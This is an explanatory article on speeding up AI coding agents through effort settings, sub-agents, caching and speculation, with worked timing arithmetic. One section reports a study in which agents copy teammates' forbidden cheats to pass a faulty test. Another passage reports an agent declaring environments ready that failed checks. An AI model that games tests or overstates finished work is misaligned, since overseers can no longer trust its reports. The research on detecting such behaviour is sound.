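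Extra thinking can also save time overall by removing later steps. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about the coding company Cursor, describes an engineer who had agents try to land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. An Opus model ran for more than twelve hours without a result. Fable 5 first flew a mission to orbit, used the data to plan the next flight, and landed after a couple of hours. Anyone tuning the loop one step at a time would see the orbital flight as a waste. This is a single anecdote, though, and Anthropic had good reason to pick a flattering one.

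### Fewer corrections

Whether more thinking is worthwhile depends largely on how much work it takes to check the result. Suppose an agent succeeds 35% of the time at low effort, taking 5 minutes per attempt, and 58% of the time at max effort, taking 30 minutes. This example uses Opus 5.5's two index scores as success rates, and the times are invented. The agent averages 14 minutes per solved task at low effort and 52 minutes at max, so low effort is much faster if an automatic test can catch the failures.

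Now suppose a person spends an hour checking each attempt. The total becomes (5 + 60)/0.35 = 186 minutes at low effort and (30 + 60)/0.58 = 155 minutes at max. Each attempt takes the agent six times as long at max effort, but the job finishes sooner because the person checks an average of 1.7 attempts per solved task instead of 2.9. The two settings take the same total time when checking takes about 33 minutes per attempt. Max effort has a larger advantage if there are some tasks the model can't solve at low effort, however many times it tries.

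People also have to step in during a run. An executive at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says in another of Anthropic's customer stories that agents before Fable could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour". Even at an hour per stretch, a four-hour job needs at least three interruptions, and the agent may sit idle each time until somebody answers. Cognition also reports that an earlier Opus model finished a database migration but left a series of subtle bugs, which delays delivery more than an obvious failure would.

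People still have to correct agents' work. On Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change, the best model scored 45.5%. Cognition writes that people have to intervene because models still have trouble inferring what the user wants and respecting unwritten constraints. With faster generation, reviewers would only see these misunderstandings sooner.

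### Faster generation

AI labs also sell the same model at a higher speed. Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and its fast mode is roughly 2.5 times as fast, or about 132 tokens per second. One way to speed up a model is to serve fewer users at once on the same chips, so fast serving usually costs more per token.

Paying more for faster tokens can be worthwhile when somebody is waiting for the output. An hour of generation at 52.8 tokens per second produces about 190,000 tokens, which would cost $3.80 at Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million. A 2.5x speedup cuts the hour to 24 minutes. Even if the faster tokens cost five times as much, the extra $15 would be less than many companies pay a developer for the 36 minutes saved. If a run starts in the evening and only has to finish by morning, the extra $15 wouldn't save anyone any waiting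 time.

Some models are much faster than this. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Inception Labs' Mercury 2 at 939 tokens per second and Multiverse Computing's HyperNova 60B at 436. That makes Mercury 2 almost 18 times as fast as Opus 5, but it is a different model, and Opus 5 led the intelligence ranking at the time.

The longer builds and tests take, the less this speed shortens the whole task. The table applies Amdahl's law to three cases and assumes that generation takes up the rest of the time.

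| Generation speedup | Tests take 10% | Tests take 40% | Tests take 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (fast mode) | 2.17x | 1.56x | 1.32x |
| 10x | 5.26x | 2.17x | 1.56x |
| 17.8x (Opus 5 to Mercury 2) | 6.64x | 2.31x | 1.61x |
| Unlimited | 10x | 2.5x | 1.67x |

If builds and tests take 40% of a run's time and generation takes the rest, generating code ten times faster makes the run 1/(0.6/10 + 0.4) = 2.17 times faster. Builds and tests then take 87% of the remaining time. Another tenfold increase in generation speed would raise the total speedup only to 2.46x, while doubling the speed of builds and tests instead would raise it to 3.8x. Real runs also include startup and network delays, which would lower these speedups.

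A faster model can take longer to finish a job if it makes more mistakes. The agent in the checkout example needs 20 minutes per attempt plus 10 minutes of checking, and it succeeds half the time, so the expected total is an hour. If tests take 40% of the attempt, a model that generates ten times as fast would cut the attempt to 9.2 minutes. But if that model succeeded only 25% of the time, the expected total would rise to (9.2 + 10)/0.25 = 77 minutes. Running the original model in fast mode, at 2.5 times the speed, would cut the attempt to 12.8 minutes and keep the 50% success rate. The expected total would then be 46 minutes, about a quarter less than the original hour.

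## Do parallel sub-agents finish sooner?

Coding agents usually take longer when they use sub-agents, although sub-agents save a lot of time on some tasks. Several copies of a model running at once produce more tokens per minute, as a faster model would, but the main agent has to divide the work and then combine the results.

### Splitting, waiting and merging

Osmani gives the example of asking Claude Code to build Link Shelf, a small web app for storing bookmarks. The main agent splits the job into database code, rules for checking input, and a web interface that uses both. It starts sub-agents on the database and the input rules at the same time, and each writes a report when it finishes. The sub-agent building the interface needs both reports, so it can't start until the slower of the other two finishes.

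Suppose planning takes 2 minutes, the database 8, the input rules 5, the interface 10 and the final tests 4. An agent working alone would need 29 minutes. With sub-agents the job would take 24 minutes, a 1.2x speedup, because only the input rules overlap with other work. Everything except the input rules is on the critical path, so writing those rules faster would save no more time.

The main agent also has to brief each sub-agent, read what it produced and resolve conflicts. If a task has s minutes of work that can't be split, w minutes that divide evenly among n sub-agents, and c minutes of briefing and merging per sub-agent, the task time is:

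T = s + w/n + c × n

T is lowest when n is close to the square root of w/c. With s = 10, w = 60 and c = 2, one agent working alone takes 70 minutes, since it has nothing to merge. Five or six sub-agents take 32 minutes, twenty take 53, and thirty take 72, which is longer than one agent alone. The main agent also has to wait for the slowest piece, so if one of six pieces takes 20 minutes instead of 10, the total rises from 32 minutes to 42.

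Osmani recommends three to five agents, based on experience. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Token use measures cost rather than speed, so the fastest team could be larger or smaller.

The three agents that Li and colleagues timed handle sub-agents differently. In Claude Code, the main agent writes a script that runs sub-agents in stages and specifies which stages depend on which. In Kimi Code, the main agent launches a batch of sub-agents from one template and waits for all of them to return. In Codex, the main agent can start a sub-agent with a single instruction and exchange messages with it while continuing its own work.

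Codex delegates early. In runs with sub-agents, it started its first one a median of 4% of the way through, compared with 22% for Claude Code and 26% for Kimi Code. But much of a typical run had little parallel work. At least two sub-agents were active for a median of 24% of the run in Codex, 53% in Claude Code and 16% in Kimi Code. If five Kimi Code sub-agents work together for 16% of a run and a single agent works for the rest, the run averages 0.84 + 5 × 0.16 = 1.64 minutes of agent work per minute of clock time. Such a run could be at most 1.64 times as fast as a single agent, even if none of the work were wasted.

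### Slower on average

Li and colleagues compared agents with and without sub-agents across 2,124 runs, keeping each agent's model, prompt, environment and time budget the same. The table shows how sub-agents changed the mean task time and, in brackets, the percentage-point change in the share of tasks fully solved.

| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +13% (0) | +59% (−24) | +7% (−18) |
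| RepoZero | +14% (+1) | +36% (−16) | +13% (+1) |
| NL2Repo | +5% (+23) | +14% (+8) | +33% (−12) |
| ProgramBench | +6% (0) | +0.5% (0) | −0.5% (0) |
| LoopsBench | +6% (+4) | +22% (+14) | +6% (0) |

Mean time rose with sub-agents in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. The exception was Kimi Code on ProgramBench, which averaged 12 seconds less, probably only because most runs hit the 40-minute limit either way. Agents used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens with sub-agents as without them. Codex solved slightly more tasks overall with sub-agents, but its token use per solved task rose from 7.7 million to 24.1 million.

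Failed runs alone could account for an average slowdown, so Li and colleagues also looked at the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without sub-agents. The run with sub-agents finished sooner in 102 of them (27.9%), and took at least 20% less time in 46 (12.6%). If sub-agents made no difference, they would finish sooner about half the time by chance. But this comparison leans toward tasks with little work to divide. At least 152 of the 366 cases were SWE-bench bugs, judging by the pass rates and overlaps the paper reports.

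Sub-agents helped quality more on larger programs. Averaged over the three agents, they changed the share of tests passed by −8.3 points on RepoZero, roughly zero on NL2Repo, +1.2 on ProgramBench and +4.3 on LoopsBench, listed here by program size, smallest first. Almost all of the RepoZero loss came from Claude Code. Over all 354 tasks, Claude Code and Kimi Code solved significantly fewer with sub-agents. Codex solved slightly more, but that gain could easily be chance.

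A higher success rate can make up for slower attempts. With sub-agents, Claude Code's mean time per task on LoopsBench rose from 75 to 92 minutes, but it solved 6 of the 28 tasks instead of 2, so its agent time per solved task fell from 17.5 hours to 7.1. Codex's agent time per solved task fell from 27 minutes to 17 on NL2Repo, but Claude Code's rose from 21 minutes to 47 on SWE-bench. The LoopsBench gain comes from four tasks that Claude Code solved only with sub-agents, and some of those may be due to luck, since each setting had one run per task.

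When runs with and without sub-agents both end at the time limit, their measured times are the same, so any benefit from sub-agents can only appear as more finished work. On ProgramBench, Codex passed 58% of tests with sub-agents and 54% without, while the other two agents passed under 2% either way. The models date from July 2026, and newer ones may be better at dividing work and detecting when a sub-agent is stuck. The high reasoning effort in these tests may also have made each extra agent slower to start producing useful work.

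### How parallel runs go wrong

To find out why sub-agents did not save more time, Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents alongside the matching runs without them. They found 804 coordination failures in 650 runs and sorted them into 28 patterns under four headings.

| What went wrong | Failures | Most common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | 229 (28.5%) | Starting too much parallel work for the time available (154) |
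| Managing sub-agents | 233 (29.0%) | Stopping sub-agents before they finished (128) |
| Passing on information | 75 (9.3%) | Retrying a failed job without its earlier progress (25) |
| Sharing files and merging | 267 (33.2%) | Overwriting files meant for submission (120) |

Half of all the failures came from too much parallel work, sub-agents that stopped early, and overwritten submissions. Overwritten submissions would be a problem with or without a deadline. But without a deadline, many of the runs that ran out of time would presumably have finished later instead of failing, and the measured slowdown would have been larger.

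Poor division of work often left the critical path as long as before. When Kimi Code had to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files, it assigned 17 sub-agents to study the program's behavior but none to write the replacement. The main agent waited for every report before it began, ran out of time while planning, and passed 0 of 785 tests. In another task, Kimi Code gave five sub-agents the parsers, scripts, documentation and other parts of a package, but assigned the core module to none of them.

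Some runs lost time after the useful work was over. In one, Claude Code finished translating part of a data-structure library into Rust, and the result passed all 39 tests. Near the deadline, it began a ten-minute wait for a sub-agent it no longer needed, and the run hit the time limit before Claude Code could report that it was done.

When sub-agents lack information, the main agent has more to fix when it combines their work. Kimi Code split a file-handling library between sub-agents writing the code and sub-agents writing its tests, without giving them a complete description of how the functions should behave. The code returned file permissions as a whole number, while the tests expected text such as "755". The first combined test run had nine failures, which the main agent had to sort out. A single agent could have made the same mistake, but it would have seen both files.

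Conflicts over shared files caused 63% of Codex's failures, which fits a design that lets the main agent and sub-agents edit at the same time. In one run, the main agent had written and built a module when a sub-agent replaced the file with a different version, and the main agent had to reconcile the two. The result still passed, so a pass rate would not show the wasted time. Claude Code had a subtler conflict when two sub-agents used the same temporary folder. Each deleted and recreated it, and one kept testing with the other's files without noticing.

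Kimi Code ran into several of these problems when it tried to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences, in 40 minutes. The main agent spent the first 17.5 minutes testing the original and writing the code all commands would share. It then divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents, which all started within 11 seconds of one another. The division was sensible because each sub-agent had its own files and a common interface.

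But the main agent assumed the sub-agents had two hours, and waited for the whole batch to finish. One sub-agent finished at 22.3 minutes and another at 26.7. The other 18 were still working when the time limit stopped them, though five had already saved their code. The main agent never ran its planned final tests. The submitted program lacked the most basic command, seq, and passed 92 of 440 tests.

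The 21% score was high for Kimi Code, which passed an average of 1.7% of tests per ProgramBench task with sub-agents. This one run accounts for about a quarter of that average. Collecting finished work at, say, 35 minutes would have left time to add missing commands and test the result. The 17.5 minutes before the split would still have limited how much time the sub-agents could save.

### When sub-agents helped

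Li and colleagues also examined 131 pairs of runs in which sub-agents raised the score or saved at least a minute and 20% of the time. In some, the sub-agents did separate pieces of a job that the main agent successfully combined. For example, Kimi Code rebuilt justext, which extracts the main text from web pages. The main agent wrote the core algorithm, and eight sub-agents handled checks and supporting files. The versions built with and without sub-agents both passed every test, but using sub-agents cut the time from 734 seconds to 468, a 1.57x speedup with nine agents.

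In other pairs, several agents attempted the same thing and the main agent chose or combined the best parts. Codex and one of its sub-agents separately rebuilt the environment for a programming game called Halite. The combined version passed 292 of 391 tests, while Codex's attempt without sub-agents didn't build and passed none. Sub-agents also caught mistakes. In a set of security exercises, a Codex sub-agent found a requirement of a signature scheme in time for the main agent to correct its solution. That run passed every check, while the run without sub-agents failed. The 131 pairs include only pairs in which the run with sub-agents did better, so they show how sub-agents can help but not how often they do.

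Running attempts in parallel saves time because the agent has to start over less often. In the checkout example, each attempt takes 20 minutes and succeeds half the time, so the agent needs an average of 40 minutes if it makes them one after another. If it runs two independent attempts at once, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, so the average falls to 20/0.75 = 27 minutes, a speedup of 1.5x. The average number of attempts rises only from 2 to 2.67, because the agent would often have needed the second attempt anyway.

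Running two attempts in parallel works best when a test can identify the successful one. If a person needs 10 minutes to check each result, and checks the second only if the first has failed, a round takes 35 minutes on average. The expected total is then 47 minutes, compared with 60 for one attempt at a time. The gain is even smaller if the attempts tend to fail on the same tasks, as Codex's two sets of SWE-bench runs did.

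### Sixteen agents writing a compiler

A large project can have plenty of parallel work at the start and very little near the end. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor.

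No main agent directed the work. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the version control system Git made the second agent choose another. The agent then made its change on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and removed its claim. Merges often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

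Early on, the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different one. Once it passed 99% of them, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, which Carlini calls "one giant task". Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no faster progress than one. The agents couldn't find the next bug until the current one was fixed, which put every bug on the critical path.

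Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A test script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it broke, the agent could compile more of those files with GCC until it had narrowed down the fault. Each agent tested a different selection, so they could find and fix different bugs at the same time. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, and finding those pairs took further tests.

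The fix required a working version of the program the agents were building, which a company may have if it is replacing old software but usually won't have for a new product. Carlini also put most of his effort into tests and other feedback for the agents, so the project took human time even though no person wrote the compiler's code.

Carlini reports no run with a single agent, so the speedup is unknown, but we can roughly estimate it from the 140 million tokens the agents wrote together. At 52.8 tokens per second, the speed of the later Opus 5, one agent would need 31 days to write that much, or 51 if tests and other waits took up 40% of its time. On those assumptions, the 16 agents were between three and four times as fast as one. The real speedup could be lower, since a single agent would not have written the duplicate fixes, or higher if the agents did not run around the clock.

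The compiler was also unfinished. It produced less efficient programs than GCC with all optimizations switched off, and it relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on x86 processors. Toward the end, new features and fixes often broke existing features. More agents would probably not have helped, because each change increasingly depended on the rest of the code.

### Divisible and sequential tasks

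*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), by Google researchers and colleagues, compares tasks that divide easily with tasks that don't. It tests nine models on six benchmarks, with agents working alone and in four kinds of team. The teams differed in whether a lead agent directed the work and whether members could talk to one another.

Teams led by one agent scored 80.8% higher than single agents on financial analysis, as mean success rose from 35% to 63%. One agent could study a company's official filings while others looked at its news and operations, and none needed the others' results to begin. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting objects in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent makes a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and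 the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed doing, and then spent much of its budget on messages.

Ordinary bug fixing was closer to the Minecraft case than to the financial one. On SWE-bench Verified, teams scored 2% to 15% below single agents, but the smaller differences are weak evidence because each setup was tested on only 20 tasks. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

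Kim and colleagues measured success rather than time, and gave teams and single agents the same total budget. Each team member therefore had fewer turns than an agent working alone, a limit that wouldn't apply to a company willing to pay for extra tokens to get a result sooner. But the tight budget can't fully explain the teams' weaker results. Li and colleagues' agents used far more tokens with sub-agents, and two of the three still solved fewer SWE-bench bugs than they did alone.

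Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Li and colleagues' results fit this threshold fairly well when single agents scored far above or below it. On SWE-bench, where agents alone solved 71% to 83% of tasks, sub-agents never raised the pass rate. On LoopsBench, where they solved 7% to 25%, two of the three agents improved with sub-agents. The fit is poorer for scores closer to the threshold. Claude Code and Kimi Code each solved 58% of the NL2Repo tasks alone, but sub-agents helped Claude Code and hurt Kimi Code. Such exceptions are unsurprising because the threshold comes from a statistical model that explains a little over a third of the variation in scores.

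Searching for security flaws divides well among agents, since they can search different files without waiting for each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared agents that coordinated through a shared forum with agents that searched independently. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the study, reports that the coordinated group found 266 flaws and the independent agents 21. However, the group used about four times as many tokens, and half its finds came from code that the independent agents had not been asked to search. In the code that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Most of the group's advantage thus came from searching more code, which raises throughput but doesn't find any particular flaw sooner.

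Much larger teams can work when a computer can check each piece separately. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem this way in 28.7 hours. Most software has fewer pieces that can be checked separately. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building multi-agent systems*, warns that people often use several agents where one would do better.

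### Faults that spread

Agents that read each other's work can also copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheats reduced the copying, but 34% of agents that saw a cheat in the reviewed record still cheated.

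In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary projects, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem had a test that agents could pass only by cheating. The rates also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

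Running several attempts at once saves less time when agents copy each other's mistakes. Two independent attempts that each succeed half the time both fail in a quarter of cases, but if the second copies the first's mistake, both fail in up to half. At that upper limit, the expected time rises from 27 minutes back to 40, the same as for a single attempt, and the agents use twice as many tokens. If the copied mistake also passes the tests, the main agent accepts it and someone has to find and fix it later. Vaid found that warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating. Three rounds after the planted cheat first appeared in the networks, 12% of agents were cheating where honest agents had posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% where they had stayed silent.

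## How much do caching, reuse and speculation save?

A single agent can also finish sooner by not repeating work it has already done, or by starting early on work it will probably need. On coding tasks, most measured speedups in total time are between 1.1x and 2x, although some techniques speed up one part of the task much more.

### Prompt caching

Without caching, the model has to process the whole conversation again on each turn. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 100,000 on the fiftieth, for a total of 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million. With prompt caching, the server stores the results of processing earlier text, so the model processes only the 2,000 new tokens each turn. The total over 50 turns is then 100,000 tokens, about 25 times fewer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that caching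 makes the model's work grow in proportion to the conversation's length instead of its square.

The server can reuse stored processing only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text, because the processing of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Switching models or changing the list of tools partway through a session forces the server to start again. Codex once caused this problem by listing the same external tools in a different order from one call to the next. When a developer changes the working directory, Codex now adds a message to the end of the conversation instead of editing an earlier one.

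Real sessions are close to the 50-turn example. *TraceLab* covers about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions by 43 developers. The average step added 1,700 to 1,800 tokens, and 95.7% of prompt tokens came from the cache. Measured task times for these agents therefore probably already include most of the benefit of caching.

Reading 25 times fewer tokens makes a task far less than 25 times faster, because models read quickly and caching doesn't speed up writing or tools. In *TraceLab*, the average step took 11.5 seconds of model time and 16.8 seconds of tool time, so 50 steps would take about 24 minutes. Without caching, the model would have to reread 2.45 million tokens. At 10,000 tokens per second, that would add 4 minutes, so caching would speed up the task by 1.17x. At 2,000 tokens per second, it would add 20 minutes, and the speedup would be 1.9x.

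Cached text also slows the model slightly, since the model reads the stored processing for every token it writes. Codex's median writing speed fell from about 74 tokens per second in conversations of 12,000 tokens to 55 in conversations of 185,000.

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested caching on web research tasks, using four models and 40 sessions per model for each caching method. The best method for each model cut costs by 41–80%, but cut the wait for the first token of a response by only 6–31%. Caching the whole conversation made GPT-4o's first token arrive 8.8% later than with no caching, perhaps because the server spent time storing search results it never reused. Coding agents may gain more, because their conversations are much longer. But the wait for the first token is only part of a step, so the saving in task time is smaller than these percentages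 suggest.

Caches also take up scarce memory on the servers' chips, so providers delete them when a session is idle. In *TraceLab*, cache misses began to appear after pauses of five minutes, and after an hour almost every step missed the cache. Most misses came when a developer returned from a pause, and only 19% of the text that servers processed from scratch was new.

On crowded servers, sessions can lose their cached text even during short tool calls. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first serves requests whose text is still in memory. When it needs space, it deletes the text of the session it expects to be away longest, judging by each session's current tool call. A file search usually ends quickly, for example, while a test run can take minutes. In tests that replayed real coding sessions, sessions finished up to about 3.5 times faster than with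 standard serving software. A lightly loaded server would gain much less because it rarely has to delete anything.

Caching can become more valuable as models get faster. OpenAI's servers used to check the whole conversation and convert it into tokens on every call. Yu and Nathan (2026) report in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that this delay was easy to overlook when models wrote 65 tokens per second, but became a bottleneck at nearly 1,000. The median step in *TraceLab* has 214 output tokens, which take 3.3 seconds to write at 65 tokens per second and 0.2 seconds at 1,000. If each call has half a second of overhead, that overhead grows from 13% of the call's time to 70%. OpenAI now keeps one connection open and stores the prepared conversation in memory, so each call sends only what is new. Together with several smaller changes, this made agent loops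 up to 40% faster.

### Copying text instead of writing it

A model writes one token at a time, but it can check several proposed tokens in one pass. In speculative decoding, a method that takes little compute drafts the next few tokens, and the model checks them together and keeps those before the first one it would not have written. The final text is the same as it would be without the draft. ByteByteGo reports that OpenAI uses a small model to write the drafts. Coding agents can use a drafting method that takes even less compute, because they often repeat code, error messages and their own earlier attempts.

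*AGSPEC* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents AgSpec, a system that drafts by copying. It looks for an earlier place where the last few tokens appeared and proposes the tokens that followed. It searches the current session, the project files the agent has opened, and a fixed collection of earlier agent runs. It usually picks the longest match, but a match from the earlier runs must be more than five tokens longer than the others, because it is more likely to be a coincidence. AgSpec also stores opened files in the format the agent will use when writing them. In a patch, for example, every copied line starts with a space or a minus sign that the original file lacks.

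AgSpec then sets how much to copy with the rule K = α × m, where K is the draft length in tokens, m is the match length, and α rises when the model accepts a whole draft and falls when it rejects part of one. With α at 1.5, a 12-token match leads to an 18-token draft. If the model accepts the first 10 tokens and adds one of its own, it has written 11 tokens in one pass instead of 11 passes. A cap on K limits the waste when matches are poor.

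Lee and colleagues tested AgSpec with three models on 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 30 from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents. AgSpec generated text 2.27 to 4.37 times as fast as ordinary generation when the server handled one request at a time, and 1.08 to 4.76 times as fast with 16 requests at once. Long drafts are riskier on a busy server because checking rejected tokens uses computing power that other requests need. In one comparison, fixed drafts of up to 32 tokens were 14% faster than drafts of up to 8 with a single request, but 30% slower with 16 requests.

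These figures measure writing speed and exclude the time spent reading and running tools. In *TraceLab*, model time was 41% of agents' response time. If the model spent all of that time writing, a 4.37x gain in writing speed would make the whole response 1.46x faster, and a 2.27x gain would make it 1.30x faster. A provider that already uses speculative decoding would gain less. AgSpec was on average 18% faster than the best earlier method in each test, which would shorten the response by only about 6%.

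The tests also used fairly small models, with 24 to 27 billion parameters, and limited conversations to 16,000 tokens, while the median step in *TraceLab* reused about 119,000 tokens. Longer sessions contain more text to copy but also make each pass slower, so AgSpec's gains could be larger or smaller in ordinary use.

### Starting the next action early

The same idea works for whole actions. While the agent waits for one step to finish, a faster model predicts the result, and the agent starts the next step from that prediction. If the prediction was wrong, the agent discards the early work and continues from the actual result.

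Even a correct guess saves only the time during which the two steps overlap. If the current step takes a seconds, the next takes b, and the guess takes g, the two steps take a + b without speculation. With a correct guess, the next step starts after g seconds, so both steps are done after a or g + b seconds, whichever is longer. The saving is the smaller of b and a − g.

For example, an agent runs tests for 60 seconds and then spends 10 seconds writing a summary. If it correctly guesses within 2 seconds that the tests will pass, it can write the summary while they run. It still has to wait for the tests, so it finishes in 60 seconds instead of 70. If the tests take 10 seconds and the next step takes 60, the same guess saves 8 seconds.

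Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, tested this approach on chess, online shopping and web search. The faster model makes several guesses at the result, and the agent launches the next call that each guess implies. When the real result arrives, the agent checks whether the call it now needs is already running. Up to 55% of next-action predictions were correct, and total time fell by up to 20%, a speedup of 1.25x.

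Part of the gap between those two percentages follows from the design. After a correct guess, the agent waits for the early call to finish before it guesses again, so at best it completes two steps in the time of one. Ye and colleagues derive a formula for long tasks, which can be written as:

Saving = p/(1 + p) × a/(a + g)

Here p is the chance that at least one guess leads to the right next call, and a and g are the average times for a real call and a guess. Perfect, instant guesses would save 50%. Instant guesses that are right 55% of the time would save 35%. At the same accuracy, guesses that take half as long as a real call would save 24%.

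An agent can save more time if it keeps guessing further steps while it waits for a tool. *SPECHOP* (Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi, 2026) tested this on search tasks and cut the time by up to 40%. It shows that the fraction of time saved by this kind of system can't exceed p(1 − r)/(1 + q), where p is the share of guesses that are right, r is the guessing time and q is the model's time per step, with both times given as fractions of the tool's time. With *TraceLab*'s average step times, q is 0.68. If guesses take a tenth as long as the tools and are right 55% of the time, the limit is 29%, or a speedup of 1.4x.

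Systems for coding agents have achieved gains of about this size. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs likely tool calls early but hides their results until all the earlier steps are confirmed. It was 1.31x faster on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 1.35x faster on 28 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. On 18 much longer sessions, it made the same progress 1.27x faster.

The share of correct guesses is a poor guide to the time saved, because a few slow calls take up most of the tool time. An agent could correctly predict hundreds of file searches and still save almost no time if it failed to predict a ten-minute test run. *AOSpec* (2026) therefore chooses guesses based on their probability of being correct multiplied by the tool time they could hide. In replays of recorded Terminal-Bench runs, it saved 11.8–32.5% of total time, with larger savings when the model wrote faster.

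Speculative tool calls can't speed up a task much if most of its time is spent running the model. *ETA* (2026) gives the example of a model that reasons at length on simulated customer service tasks, where tools took only 4.1% of the time. Saving all of that time would make the tasks 1.043x faster.

Early actions must also be easy to undo. An agent can safely read a file or run tests in a copy of the project before it knows whether it needs to, but not publish a package or delete customer records. As a further safeguard, *SPORK* uses an early result only if the tool and all its inputs exactly match the call the model eventually makes.

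### Speculating on project setup

Speculation works well for installing a project's software and getting its tests to run, because commands can take minutes to fail and many failures have standard repairs. Shi and colleagues built a system called SpecBuild that speculates in two ways. First, it plans several setups, such as ones with different operating systems or language versions, tries them at once, and keeps the first that its agent considers complete. Second, before running a slow command, it asks a model how the command might fail. It then runs the original command alongside a version with the predicted repair, and uses the repaired version only if the original fails.

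On frostdb, SpecBuild predicted that Go's tools would be missing and prepared to install them, so it finished in 11.4 minutes instead of 28.5.

Shi and colleagues then tested SpecBuild on 334 tasks from 40 projects in nine programming languages. With three models, it was 22.4–41.6% faster than the most successful existing system, and its success rate was 6.4 to 12 percentage points higher. They also measured each kind of speculation separately using DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

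| Setup method | Average time | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a time | 57.4 min | 22.2% | $0.014 |
| Several planned routes at once | 32.7 min | 29.9% | $0.045 |
| Several routes plus predicted repairs | 28.0 min | 30.8% | $0.048 |
| Five independent agents at once | 52.6 min | 24.8% | $0.058 |

Most of the time saved came from trying different routes in parallel, which gave a 1.76x speedup. Predicting failures gave a further 1.17x. Five agents without coordinated plans were only 1.09x faster than one, presumably because they often tried similar routes. Three routes were enough to bring the average time down to about 29 minutes, and a fourth and fifth mostly added cost.

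Taking the first finished result is risky, though. SpecBuild's agent declared 46.7% of the environments ready, but only 30.8% passed the benchmark's checks. About a third of the environments it declared ready would therefore have needed fixing later, and the 28-minute average doesn't include that time.

### Reusing solved patterns

Agents can also reuse what they learned on earlier tasks. A skill file contains written instructions for one kind of job, such as releasing a new version, which the agent reads when that job comes up. A memory of past runs records what worked and what failed. A script replaces the model's step-by-step decisions with ordinary code. It is the most like a compiled program of the three, because the model works out the procedure once and the computer can then run it many times.

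The average time with stored patterns is:

T = hC + (1 − h)F

Here h is the share of work that a stored pattern fits, C is the time with the pattern, and F is the full time without it. If patterns fit 60% of the work and cut its time by 90%, T is 0.6 × 0.1F + 0.4F = 0.46F, a speedup of 2.2x. Making the patterns instant would raise this only to 2.5x. Extending them to 80% of the work instead would raise it to 3.6x, so finding more patterns would help more than speeding up the existing ones.

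A script can rarely cut the time by nine-tenths if the job involves slow tools. Suppose a release takes 12 steps, each with *TraceLab*'s average of 11.5 seconds of model time and 16.8 seconds of tool time. The agent takes 340 seconds to do it step by step. With a script, it needs only one model call but the same tool work, which takes 213 seconds, so C is 0.63F. If scripts like this fit 60% of the work, the overall speedup is 1.3x, compared with 2.2x if they cut the time by nine-tenths. A script that runs independent tools at the same time, or skips unnecessary ones, would do better.

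Codex's Code Mode does part of this within a single task. According to ByteByteGo, the model writes a short program that calls several tools and returns only the final answer. The program can run independent calls in parallel and keep intermediate results out of the conversation. If the agent saved the program, it would not have to write it again for the next similar task.

Writing a reliable script takes time, so it saves time overall only on repeated jobs. If a script cuts a 20-minute procedure to 2 minutes but takes an hour to write and test, the total time saved exceeds that hour on the fourth run.

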